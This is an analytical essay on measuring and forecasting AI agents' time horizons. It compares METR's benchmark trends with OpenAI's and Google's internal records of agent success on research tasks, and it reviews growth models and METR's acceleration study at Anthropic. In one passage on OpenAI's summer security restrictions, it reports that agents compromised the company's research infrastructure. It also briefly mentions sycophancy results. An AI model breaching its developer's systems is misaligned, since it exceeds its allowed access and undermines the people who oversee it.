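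If the advantage held up on all three, the growth would be hard to dismiss as an artefact of the test. METR would need many tasks and several generations of models, not just one pair, because the uncertainty from the choice of tasks is often a factor of two in either direction, as large as the effect in the example.

Records of companies' own tasks offer another comparison, because those tasks were not written to resemble METR's. If training aimed at the test has made the trend steeper, horizons measured on the test should grow faster than those on real work. Naam reports a widening gap for June to October 2026, but this doesn't settle the question, because it compares OpenAI's real tasks with extrapolations of the METR chart, not with new measurements on the test.

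## Records of agents' work inside AI companies

In September 2026, OpenAI published the first success rates for agents on work that its own researchers had assigned, and it published a fuller set on 18 November. Google released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Nobody wrote these assignments to test an AI, so they avoid some of the problems with METR's suite. But they have other problems, because researchers choose which work to give the agents and nobody times a person doing the same job.

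### How OpenAI estimates success

In September, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether other agents had done what researchers asked. "Researchers" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, and counted only those whose outcome it could establish. Its charts leave out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

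Leaving out assignments with unclear outcomes probably raises the agents' measured success rate. If it is hard to tell afterwards whether a task succeeded, it was probably also hard for the agent to tell while doing it. If a third of all assignments had unclear outcomes and agents succeeded on a quarter of those, a measured success rate of 46% on the rest would mean 39% overall. Real assignments are messier than benchmark tasks, but OpenAI's sample still favours the ones that are easier to check.

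The September charts also counted tasks that agents completed with help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The main November figures are for agents working on their own, which is closer to how METR tests them:

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 | Change in the odds |
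|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9-fold |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6-fold |

At that pace, the odds of success would grow about sixfold a year on the shorter tasks and ninefold on the longer ones, compared with about sixfold a year for tasks of a fixed length on METR's suite. If the assignments in March and October were comparable, agents improved at least as fast on OpenAI's own work as on METR's tests. This is evidence against the view that rapid progress is confined to benchmarks, although it comes from one company over seven months.

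### Large differences between kinds of work

Agents' success depends heavily on what researchers ask them to do, a pattern OpenAI calls jagged. Most of the rates below come from OpenAI's November summary, but the figures for technical questions and for training and evaluation environments come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

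| Assignment | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

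The gap between success rates of 79% and 25% is 2.4 in log-odds. Judging by the drop in success between OpenAI's two length ranges, tasks would have to be roughly 20 to 40 times longer for the success rate to fall that much. Monitoring assignments may be shorter on average, which would explain some of the gap. Even so, a single time horizon for "AI research" would hide very large differences between the jobs that make it up.

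The time a person spends on monitoring can also overstate how hard it is. Someone who watches a training run for four hours spends most of that time looking at the same few graphs. METR would count this as a short task repeated many times. If OpenAI counts all four hours, some of its long tasks are much easier than their length suggests.

The records show very little about how research directions are chosen. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work in September, high-level planning accounted for a minimal share. Its November report therefore adds interviews with researchers about where the main ideas behind recent models came from. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la...* (2026), researchers credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the report, some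 pretraining researchers said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the company records to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong about real work. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's agents and nine minutes for Google's. He then uses the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the horizons that the METR chart would imply, assuming that the horizon doubles with every five points. These estimates are 33 times the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. He estimates that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, is too high by a factor of more than 100.

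Multiplying back gives benchmark-based horizons of nearly nine hours for OpenAI's agents and a little over six for Google's. METR has not measured an 80% horizon as long as either. The longest on the version of its chart that Naam shows is Claude Mythos Preview's four hours, 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. On a linear scale, then, a little over half of the 33-fold gap comes from extrapolating beyond what METR has tested. The extrapolation may still be right, since OpenAI's researchers were using newer models by October.

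Naam raises OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the tools that agents use. The adjustment favours OpenAI, and it is necessary because impossible requests can distort an 80% horizon much as broken tasks distort a 99% one. Naam reports that varying the adjustment leaves his overall conclusions largely unchanged.

The figure for Google covers a single period, so it cannot show a trend. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) is consistent with agents having a modest role there. It concludes that AI research and development has not significantly accelerated end to end, and that people remain involved in the parts Google is automating.

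A constant 33-fold error would delay every milestone by about five doublings, which is 15 months if horizons double every 89 days and nearly three years if they double every 207 days. This would matter a great deal to anyone who expects AI to automate research in 2027, but it wouldn't delay automation by decades. Naam's larger claim is that the gap widened between June and October.

### A rough check of the growth rate

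The two ranges of task length in OpenAI's summary allow a rough check of this. One can treat tasks of two to four hours as taking 2.8 hours and tasks of four to eight hours as taking 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and then draw METR's curve through the two success rates for each month.

The midpoints are one doubling apart, so the slope b is the difference between the log-odds. In March the log-odds were −1.21 and −1.90, which gives a b of 0.69. In October they were −0.16 and −0.62, which gives a b of 0.46. Extending each line to even odds gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 133 minutes in October. That is a doubling about every five months, which is close to METR's pace. But the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, which would be one doubling every 19 months.

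The benchmark-based estimate grew much faster than that. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's internal capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI measured 14 points a year from late 2024. The two indices combine different tests, but at five points per doubling, both imply that 80% horizons double about every four months. At that rate, horizons would more than triple over seven months, compared with growth of less than a third under the two-point calculation, a gap that so far supports Naam.

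However, the slow growth at 80% comes entirely from the flatter line in October, and a small change in one success rate would remove it. If agents had completed 30% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the line would have been as steep as in March. The 80% horizon would then have been 36 minutes instead of 16, even though agents had done worse on the long tasks. METR's curve has the same defect, but it is severe in this calculation because the shorter of the two ranges is already about ten times as long as the 80% horizon being calculated.

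The result also changes with other reasonable assumptions:

| Assumption | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ranges as published | 51 to 133 min | 5 months | 13 to 16 min | 19 months |
| Longer tasks placed at 5 hours | 63 to 139 min | 6 months | 20 to 25 min | 23 months |
| 10% of requests impossible | 60 to 181 min | 4 months | 15 to 26 min | 9 months |
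| 20% of requests impossible | 72 to 248 min | 4 months | 19 to 44 min | 6 months |
| Same slope in both months | 37 to 150 min | 3.5 months | 7 to 28 min | 3.5 months |

The last assumption has some support, because a single slope for all agents made the best predictions on METR's own data. A fixed share of impossible requests lowers success rates and also hides more of the improvement as agents get better, because their success rates approach a ceiling below 100%. In the rows for these requests, correcting for this makes the 80% horizon grow two to three times as fast.

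The 50% horizon doubles every three and a half to six months under all these assumptions. The doubling time for the 80% horizon ranges from three and a half months to almost two years, so these success rates can't show whether Naam's gap is widening.

Naam had OpenAI's monthly charts of success by task length, and success rates on short tasks would be much better evidence about an 80% horizon than success rates on long ones. If success on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes hardly rose while success on long ones doubled, the curve did flatten. His figure of 16 minutes includes an upward adjustment, while the two-point calculation gives 16 without one, which suggests that agents do a little worse on OpenAI's short tasks than a line through the long ones would predict.

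A flatter curve still wouldn't prove that agents had stopped becoming more reliable. Agents may fail on short assignments mostly because a request is unclear or a tool breaks, and a better model might not help much with either. These failures matter to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but they are weaker evidence of the model's ability, and a company can reduce them by repairing its tools or teaching its staff to write clearer requests.

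Naam's comparison also starts in June, whereas OpenAI's summary compares March with October. If most of the improvement came before June, horizons could have grown quickly over the longer period and slowly over the shorter one. OpenAI also introduced security restrictions that summer. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with significant restrictions. From 7 August it confined the Astra model to more secure research environments. These restrictions may have made some assignments harder for agents to complete, in which case part of any slowdown would be temporary. OpenAI's September report doesn't estimate their effect on success rates.

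### Whose hours the horizons count

Some of the gap in level may arise because METR and OpenAI measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know the code, the same task would get a much lower figure. Naam acknowledges this and cites an estimate that an expert can be up to ten times as fast. He adds that *AI 2027* used METR's kind of task length and warned that real work might differ from it. He thinks a factor of ten can't account for gaps of 33 and 41.

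In METR's experiment on its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, which gives a range of possible correction factors. The contractors' extra time looked more like a fixed 64 to 93 minutes per job than a multiple, so the table also includes a fixed correction. For OpenAI, adding 64 to 93 minutes to the 16-minute horizon gives 80 to 109 minutes, compared with the benchmark-based estimate of 528 minutes.

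| Difference between outsiders and insiders | Remaining gap, OpenAI | Remaining gap, Google | Delay implied for OpenAI, doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 41 | 15 months | 34 months |
| Outsiders take 5 times as long | 6.6 | 8.2 | 8 months | 19 months |
| Outsiders take 18 times as long | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3 months | 6 months |
| Outsiders need 64 to 93 extra minutes | 4.8 to 6.6 | 3.6 to 5.1 | 7 to 8 months | 15 to 19 months |

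A difference in units could therefore explain most of the gap, leaving a factor of about two to eight. Messier work might account for a remainder of about that size, judging by the fourfold drop in GPT-5's horizon if reviewers rejected half of its passing solutions. But the contractor figures come from only four issues in one small codebase. The correction also applies only if OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced insider, and OpenAI describes them only as the time a human would take.

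OpenAI's code is surely harder to learn than METR's. If a newcomer needed eight and a half hours to get to know it before starting a 16-minute job, that would explain the entire gap. That much time seems plausible for a first day at a large AI company.

This explanation conflicts with Naam's account of growth, though. Suppose an outsider always needs eight and a half hours to learn the code, and the benchmark-based horizon has just reached nearly nine. Four months earlier, that horizon would have been about half as long, too short to learn the code in. Agents would then have had no 80% horizon on insiders' work in June, and that horizon would have grown rapidly once the benchmark-based one passed eight and a half hours. Naam reports slow growth from an existing horizon. If he is right, a fixed learning time can't be the whole explanation, and agents must also be worse at OpenAI's work for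 reasons that haven't gone away.

The gap is also smaller at a 50% success rate than at 80%. The calculated 50% horizon of 133 minutes is about a seventh of METR's figure of roughly 16 hours for Mythos Preview, while the calculated 80% horizon is a fifteenth of METR's. A fixed learning time would produce this pattern, since it matters less on longer jobs. Failures caused by unclear requests and broken tools, or errors in the estimates of human time, would also produce it, because they flatten the curve of success rate against job length. With a slope of 0.6, the average on METR's suite, a 50% horizon of 133 minutes would come with an 80% horizon of 27 minutes instead of the calculated 16.

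### What researchers choose to delegate

METR gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers gave their agents different tasks in October than in March. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that this change may explain part of the rise in the agents' success.

Researchers are likely to try harder tasks as agents improve. OpenAI reported signs of this in September, saying that delegation of higher-level and longer work was becoming more common. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of the effect, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. If the October tasks were harder than the March tasks of the same length, agents improved more than the success rates indicate, and the slow growth Naam found is partly due to the harder tasks.

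But technical help and monitoring runs were also among the kinds of work that grew most between January and August, and these are close to the two assignments with the highest success rates in the November report. A shift towards work that agents do well raises the average success rate even if no model improves.

Suppose that, on tasks of two to four hours, agents always complete 60% of monitoring tasks and 15% of other tasks. If monitoring makes up 18% of the tasks, overall success is 23%. If its share grows to 30%, success rises to about 28%. Without better models, success would reach 46% only if monitoring made up 69% of the tasks, which is far too large a shift to be likely. A change in the mix could plausibly account for several points of the increase, but not for most of it.

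Researchers also learn which requests work. They may write clearer instructions, split up awkward tasks, or do the tasks they expect agents to fail at themselves. These habits raise the success rate and make agents more useful, but they aren't evidence of a better model. Even an accurate success rate on delegated tasks overstates how much of a researcher's whole job agents could do, because the data exclude work that nobody would give an agent.

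OpenAI could separate these effects by giving its March and October models the same sample of past assignments. It would have to restore the code and data as they were at the time, which is laborious but possible for a company that keeps records of both. Even without this test, reporting the change in success for each kind of work, as well as each length, would help.

### Heavy use of unreliable agents

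OpenAI's researchers use their agents heavily despite an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Valued at the list prices customers would pay, rather than at OpenAI's own costs, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. The top tenth used at least $23,000 worth. Each researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

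OpenAI also asked its staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Infobae reports a smaller survey in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having both a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

People were answering hypothetical questions about tools their own employer makes, so the exact percentages mean little. Heavy use doesn't prove the tools are valuable either, since the researchers don't pay for them. But together with the success rates, the figures show that an 80% horizon can be a misleading measure of usefulness. At peak times two thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once, and they lose little by discarding failed work when the failures are easy to spot.

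According to TechRadar, OpenAI found that agents need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Agents also struggled with planning experiments and research judgment. As agents do more of the other work, these tasks will take up a growing share of researchers' time and limit how far research speeds up. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its measures of agent use.

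The low 80% horizon is also compatible with OpenAI's September announcement that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do some well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Extending the October lines to a task of three working days gives a success rate of 13 to 17%, depending on the slope. An agent with that success rate sometimes completes tasks of several days, but a manager would be unwise to rely on it for any particular one.

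### Companies reporting on themselves

The companies that sell these models also choose which tasks to count, how to judge them and which results to publish. Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's analysis because the assignments are confidential. An AI classifier judges which assignments succeeded, and it may pass work that looks finished but that people later have to redo.

A company may have reasons to shade its results in either direction. OpenAI had publicly set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, and high success rates helped it claim that it had met the goal. But a company may also prefer low rates, to reassure regulators that its models are not about to improve themselves. Results can also be shaded more subtly, through the choice of comparisons. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi found that Google's safety report compared the new model with different predecessors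 on different measures so that it always came out ahead. He saw this most clearly in the results on sycophancy rather than AI research, but it is a reason for caution about any figure in the report.

One reason to trust the success rates is that they are much less flattering than the benchmark scores the same companies advertise. OpenAI published the 25% alongside the 79%, and a company trying only to sell its models would probably have left out the 25%.

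Anthropic has released nothing as detailed, and Naam criticises the company for this. Anthropic did let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, but thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the published version of the study omits the analysis of bottlenecks. Naam's comparison therefore covers two companies, and only OpenAI's data extend over time.

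OpenAI argues that governments should require AI companies to track and publish such measures. Publication would be more useful if an outside group could draw a random sample of assignments, have people judge the results, and time experienced employees on some of the same assignments. Even a few dozen timings would show whether OpenAI's 16 minutes and METR's hours are on the same scale.

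## Models of future growth and the record of past extrapolations

OpenAI's records cover seven months, which is too short to show where growth is heading. METR's chart covers seven years but doesn't identify what causes the doublings, so it can't show whether they will continue. Forecasters have proposed reasons growth might slow or speed up, and by late 2026 some of their predictions could be compared with measurements.

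### An S-curve through METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the evidence supports a curve that levels off about as well as an exponential. They took METR's 50% horizons for 15 models that were the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, and fitted this curve:

h = γ · σ(δ₁ · d + δ₂)

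Here h is the horizon, d is the model's release date, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped function that rises from zero to one. The constant γ is the ceiling that horizons approach, while δ₁ and δ₂ determine how steeply and when the curve rises. The horizon gains the most minutes per month at the turning point, where it is half of γ. In their fit, the turning point was 6 June 2025, so growth had already begun to slow.

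That date implies an approximate ceiling. On the original suite, METR measured o3, released in April 2025, at 94 minutes and Grok 4, released in July, at 109. If the curve passed between those values in June, the ceiling, γ, is between 3 hours 8 minutes and 3 hours 38 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and METR measured its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the same suite. The fit doesn't include it, although METR added it to its public tracker on 19 December, seven weeks before the date on the paper. The interval around that estimate included horizons below the ceiling. Opus 4.6 is harder to reconcile with the curve. METR's newer suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and a ceiling raised by the same percentage would still be under six hours. The horizon is about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and 16 for Claude Mythos Preview.

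The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But these figures measure errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimises errors in its logarithm. Without the logarithm, missing a 170-minute horizon by 10% counts for much more than mistaking a 30-second horizon for a five-minute one. The S-curve therefore scored well by following the last few models closely. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. METR objects to S-curves because their early part looks exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different ceilings.

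Their second model is more interesting because it gives a reason for the slowdown. It separates what a model learns in its basic training from its ability to reason step by step, which companies began to train for with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

The base ability b and the reasoning ability r each follow an S-curve, and r is zero for models without reasoning. Multiplying S-curves can produce something that looks exponential for a long time. Each S-curve grows at a steady percentage rate well before its turning point and hardly grows well after it. The product's growth rate is the sum of the factors' growth rates, so the product keeps growing as long as at least one technology is still in its early phase. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of evenly spaced S-curves. Growth slows as each technology matures and stops after the last one does,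 unless somebody invents another.

In the fitted model, base ability passed its turning point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning would pass its turning point on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

OpenAI has since published a measure of base ability. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the company released its models' perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any training in reasoning. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. That supports the claim that base ability had levelled off and that reasoning and other later training produced most of the gains. But perplexity has been improving again since GPT-5.3, and a curve fitted to earlier models could not have predicted that. (The amount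 of test text was small, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement.)

METR also reported in November 2026 that horizons were still growing exponentially, at least on tasks that a program can check. Four months after the predicted bend is too early to be certain, and Ge and colleagues never claimed to have ruled out exponential growth. Their specific curves have predicted badly, but growth may still depend on a supply of new technologies.

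### If computing power grows more slowly

AI companies have made much of their progress by using more computing power, both to train bigger models and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Their spending can't keep multiplying indefinitely, since after about 2030 the same growth would cost trillions of dollars. Once companies can no longer rapidly increase the number of chips they buy, better chips alone might increase computing power only about 1.5-fold a year.

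Whitfill and co-authors have forecast time horizons under slower growth in computing power. They found that it had historically grown three- to fourfold a year, and that time horizons had grown at about the same rate. If the two stay in proportion, the doubling time of the horizon is 12 · ln(2) / ln(g) months, where g is the factor by which computing power grows each year. Starting from a 16-hour horizon, this gives:

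| Yearly growth in computing power | Doubling time | Time to a one-month horizon | Time to a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 2-fold | 12 months | 3.4 years | 7 years |
| 1.5-fold | 20 months | 5.8 years | 12 years |

The delay is greater for longer horizons and also depends on when the slowdown starts. If horizons reach one month before spending levels off, the slowdown can delay only milestones beyond one month.

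The proportional relationship between time horizons and computing power has been less reliable recently. Since 2024, horizons on METR's newer suite have grown roughly tenfold a year, although computing power didn't start growing faster. Either horizons depend less on computing power than the older data suggested, or something temporarily boosted them.

### A boost from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning could have provided such a boost. When companies began using it to train models to reason and act as agents, it took up a small share of their computing power. They could increase that share by moving resources from other training, so the computing power used for reinforcement learning could grow much faster than the total. This can't continue once reinforcement learning takes up most of the total.

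Suppose that reinforcement learning starts with 5% of a company's training budget and grows tenfold a year, while the whole budget grows fourfold. Its share rises to 12.5% after one year, 31% after two and 78% after three. During the fourth year it would need more computing power than the company has. From then on, it could grow only as fast as the budget, and time horizons would presumably grow at something like their earlier pace again.

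The boost would still have a lasting effect on the length of horizons. If horizons double every three and a half months instead of every seven for two years, they end up about 11 times as long as they otherwise would, a gain that would have taken two more years at the slower rate. A return to seven-month doublings wouldn't undo that gain, but going from 16 hours to one month would then take two years instead of one.

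People who made this argument in early 2026 expected growth to slow that year and return to the old pace in 2027. Kinniment and colleagues found that growth was still exponential, which is evidence against an early slowdown but doesn't rule out one in 2027. OpenAI's base models have also started improving again, which shows that companies can make progress in other ways as reinforcement learning becomes more expensive.

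### Why doublings might get easier

Another argument is that growth must eventually become faster than exponential. An AI that can do work of any length has an infinite time horizon. If every doubling takes the same amount of time, horizons become very long but never infinite, so if anyone builds such an AI, doublings must get quicker beforehand. Thomas Kwa, in his January note for METR, considers this a good argument. It doesn't show when the change will begin, and anyone who doubts that such an AI is possible has no reason to accept it.

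Forecasters therefore have to decide how the difficulty of doublings changes. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has a parameter for this in its timelines model, called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor". In a simplified version, one can call it q and let each doubling take q times as long as the one before. If the first takes D months, then n doublings take

D · (1 − q^n) / (1 − q)

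If q is 1, this formula doesn't apply, and n doublings take n · D months. If q is below 1, the total time can never exceed D / (1 − q), so the horizon becomes infinite by a definite date. The following table starts from a 16-hour horizon and assumes the first doubling takes four months. Its second milestone, 125 working years, is the threshold Moss's forecasts used for a fully automated coder.

| q | Time to a one-month horizon | Time to a 125-year horizon | Time to an infinite horizon |
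|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11 months | 1.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 0.9 | 12 months | 2.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 14 months | 4.6 years | never |
| 1.1 | 15 months | 9.2 years | never |

The parameter hardly affects the time to the first milestone, but it changes the time to the second from under two years to more than nine. Kwa reports that in the actual AI Futures model, this parameter alone can move the arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to determine it. METR's record includes one clear speed-up, around 2024, which reinforcement learning may explain without any change in the difficulty of doublings.

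Cotra suggests, more concretely, that longer tasks might become easier to reach because they are easier to divide. Debugging one failing test is nearly impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month-long software project is easier to divide, and people nearly always divide projects that take years. Many of these multi-year projects may be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might complete much larger projects, with some agents planning the work and others carrying out the parts.

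Cotra doubts this will fully work. Members of a team benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing a six-month project into parts that don't require that understanding might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than people do.

A researcher at METR has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need, instead of one person. The two measures were about the same for the tasks in METR's suite at the time. They may diverge for longer projects, and steady growth in team time would then mean faster-than-exponential growth in solo time. However, some of that growth would come from the choice of unit, and METR tries to exclude tasks that people can trivially split. A forecaster should check whether a predicted one-year horizon refers to one long, indivisible problem or to a project that ten people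 could finish in a few weeks.

### What the old trend predicted

When METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Extending the trend from that model's 59 minutes in February 2025 gives these predictions:

| Model | Seven-month trend | Measured on TH1.1 | Measured / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1 hour 40 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2.1 |
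| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2 hours 25 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3 hours | about 12 hours | 4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (reading of May 2026) | 4 hours | roughly 16 hours | 4 |

The trend underpredicted the measured horizon every time. These horizons are all longer than the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where length in minutes is a poor guide to ability. The change of task suite explains part of the difference, since GPT-5 scored only 2 hours 18 minutes on the original suite. Measurement noise may explain more of it, since correcting for errors in the human times lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, though this is still two and a half times the prediction.

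A fourfold lead is two doublings, or 14 months of progress at the old rate. If the doubling time returned to seven months and agents kept that lead, they would reach a one-month horizon in spring 2028 instead of mid-2029. So far, people who objected that the original extrapolation was too aggressive have been wrong about the measurements on METR's kind of task.

Some forecasts of faster-than-exponential growth were too aggressive, at least for a while. A commenter on tdo's post read the *AI 2027* chart as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, and the commenter doubted that any model would do eight times better that year. None did, and Opus 4.5 scored 27 minutes, about a ninth of the prediction. Another commenter noted that the scenario had predicted 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August, when the best score was about 75%.

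But the chart that Naam reproduces shows Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026, so a model reached the predicted level within months of the predicted date, although on a different suite. The ninefold error in December, which had looked like strong evidence against the forecast, meant that the forecast was only a few months early. When a curve is steep, a large error in the horizon on a given date corresponds to a small error in timing. By the same reasoning, one close match in 2026 does not show that the rest of the curve is right.

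### Forecasts made in 2026

In January, Cotra forecast METR's best 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. When Opus 4.6 came out the following month, METR's data had 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Cotra decided that ten more months of progress would probably take agents well past 24 hours, and raised her guess to over 100 hours.

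Her new guess depends on both the starting point and the growth rate. This table extends two estimates for Opus 4.6 to the end of 2026:

| Doubling time | From 12 hours | From 7 hours 38 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 36 hours | 23 hours |
| 131 days | 68 hours | 43 hours |
| 89 days | 155 hours | 98 hours |

At the old rate, and with the correction for noise, Cotra's original median of 24 hours would have been almost exactly right. Only the fastest rate takes the horizon to around 100 hours or more. Cotra revised her forecast after a single noisy reading, and TH1.1 can't show whether she was right to do so, because its readings above 16 hours are unreliable. She expected this problem, and her new forecast was for what the horizon would be if METR could measure it.

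METR's update of 20 November, which uses the longer tasks of its TH2 suite, gives a better idea of the growth rate. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. This is between the 2.9 months (89 days) that METR measured on TH1.1 for the period since 2024 and the 4.3 months (131 days) for the period since 2023. It amounts to tenfold growth a year, a rate that looked like a possible aberration in early 2026.

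The estimate could still change with the choice of tasks, as it did when METR introduced TH1.1, although the new doubling time since 2023 stayed within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. Errors in the human times matter less, because the change of under 10% that ErnestScribbler found would move the estimate from 3.6 months to between 3.2 and 4 months. It is therefore hard to argue that horizons on METR's tasks had returned to their pre-2024 pace by late 2026. They had not clearly accelerated beyond the pace of 2024 and 2025 either, so a forecast of much faster growth needs other evidence.

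### METR's study at Anthropic

Some of that evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's AI research. They had access to unreleased models' benchmark scores, data on training and computing power, and interviews with employees.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

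METR attributes most of the present acceleration to AI, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate as 80%. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without its help progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI mainly helps people with their research and has so far contributed little fully autonomously.

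Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgment more than it should. Even METR and Anthropic researchers who saw all the evidence were unsure how to combine it.

The finding also depends partly on unreleased models. thezvi grants that with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos brought a jump but no lasting change in the rate. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and adding internal models raised it to 1.9. Internal models are relevant because they are the ones Anthropic's researchers use. But if the earlier models are dated by public release and the newest by internal completion, the newest appear too early on the chart, which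 exaggerates the acceleration.

METR lists reasons for error in both directions. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate progress on other work. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, and if a normal rate would have been 25% higher, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. But the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects in the real world, and further automation could speed up progress again.

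### How much faster researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much algorithmic progress would have to speed up to double the overall rate of AI progress. She hadn't worked on the study or seen the unredacted version. She assumes that a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add. If better algorithms normally provide half of the growth, and training compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast. If they provide two thirds, it has to become 2.5 times as fast.

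Algorithmic progress depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that progress is proportional to the square root of each, so labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a two- to threefold speed-up, which requires a four- to ninefold increase in effective labour. She raises her estimate to about tenfold because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones sooner.

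In informal polls at Anthropic, staff estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good, but Infobae reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals doesn't necessarily speed up the company by the same amount.

The calculation can also start from researchers' productivity. If AI doubles it, algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor of 1.41, the square root of two. When algorithms provide half of all progress, total progress speeds up by a factor of only 1.2. A fourfold increase in productivity speeds up total progress by a factor of 1.5. Under these assumptions, modest help from AI can't explain a 1.9-fold acceleration, so anyone who attributes most of it to AI needs evidence of very large gains in researchers' productivity.

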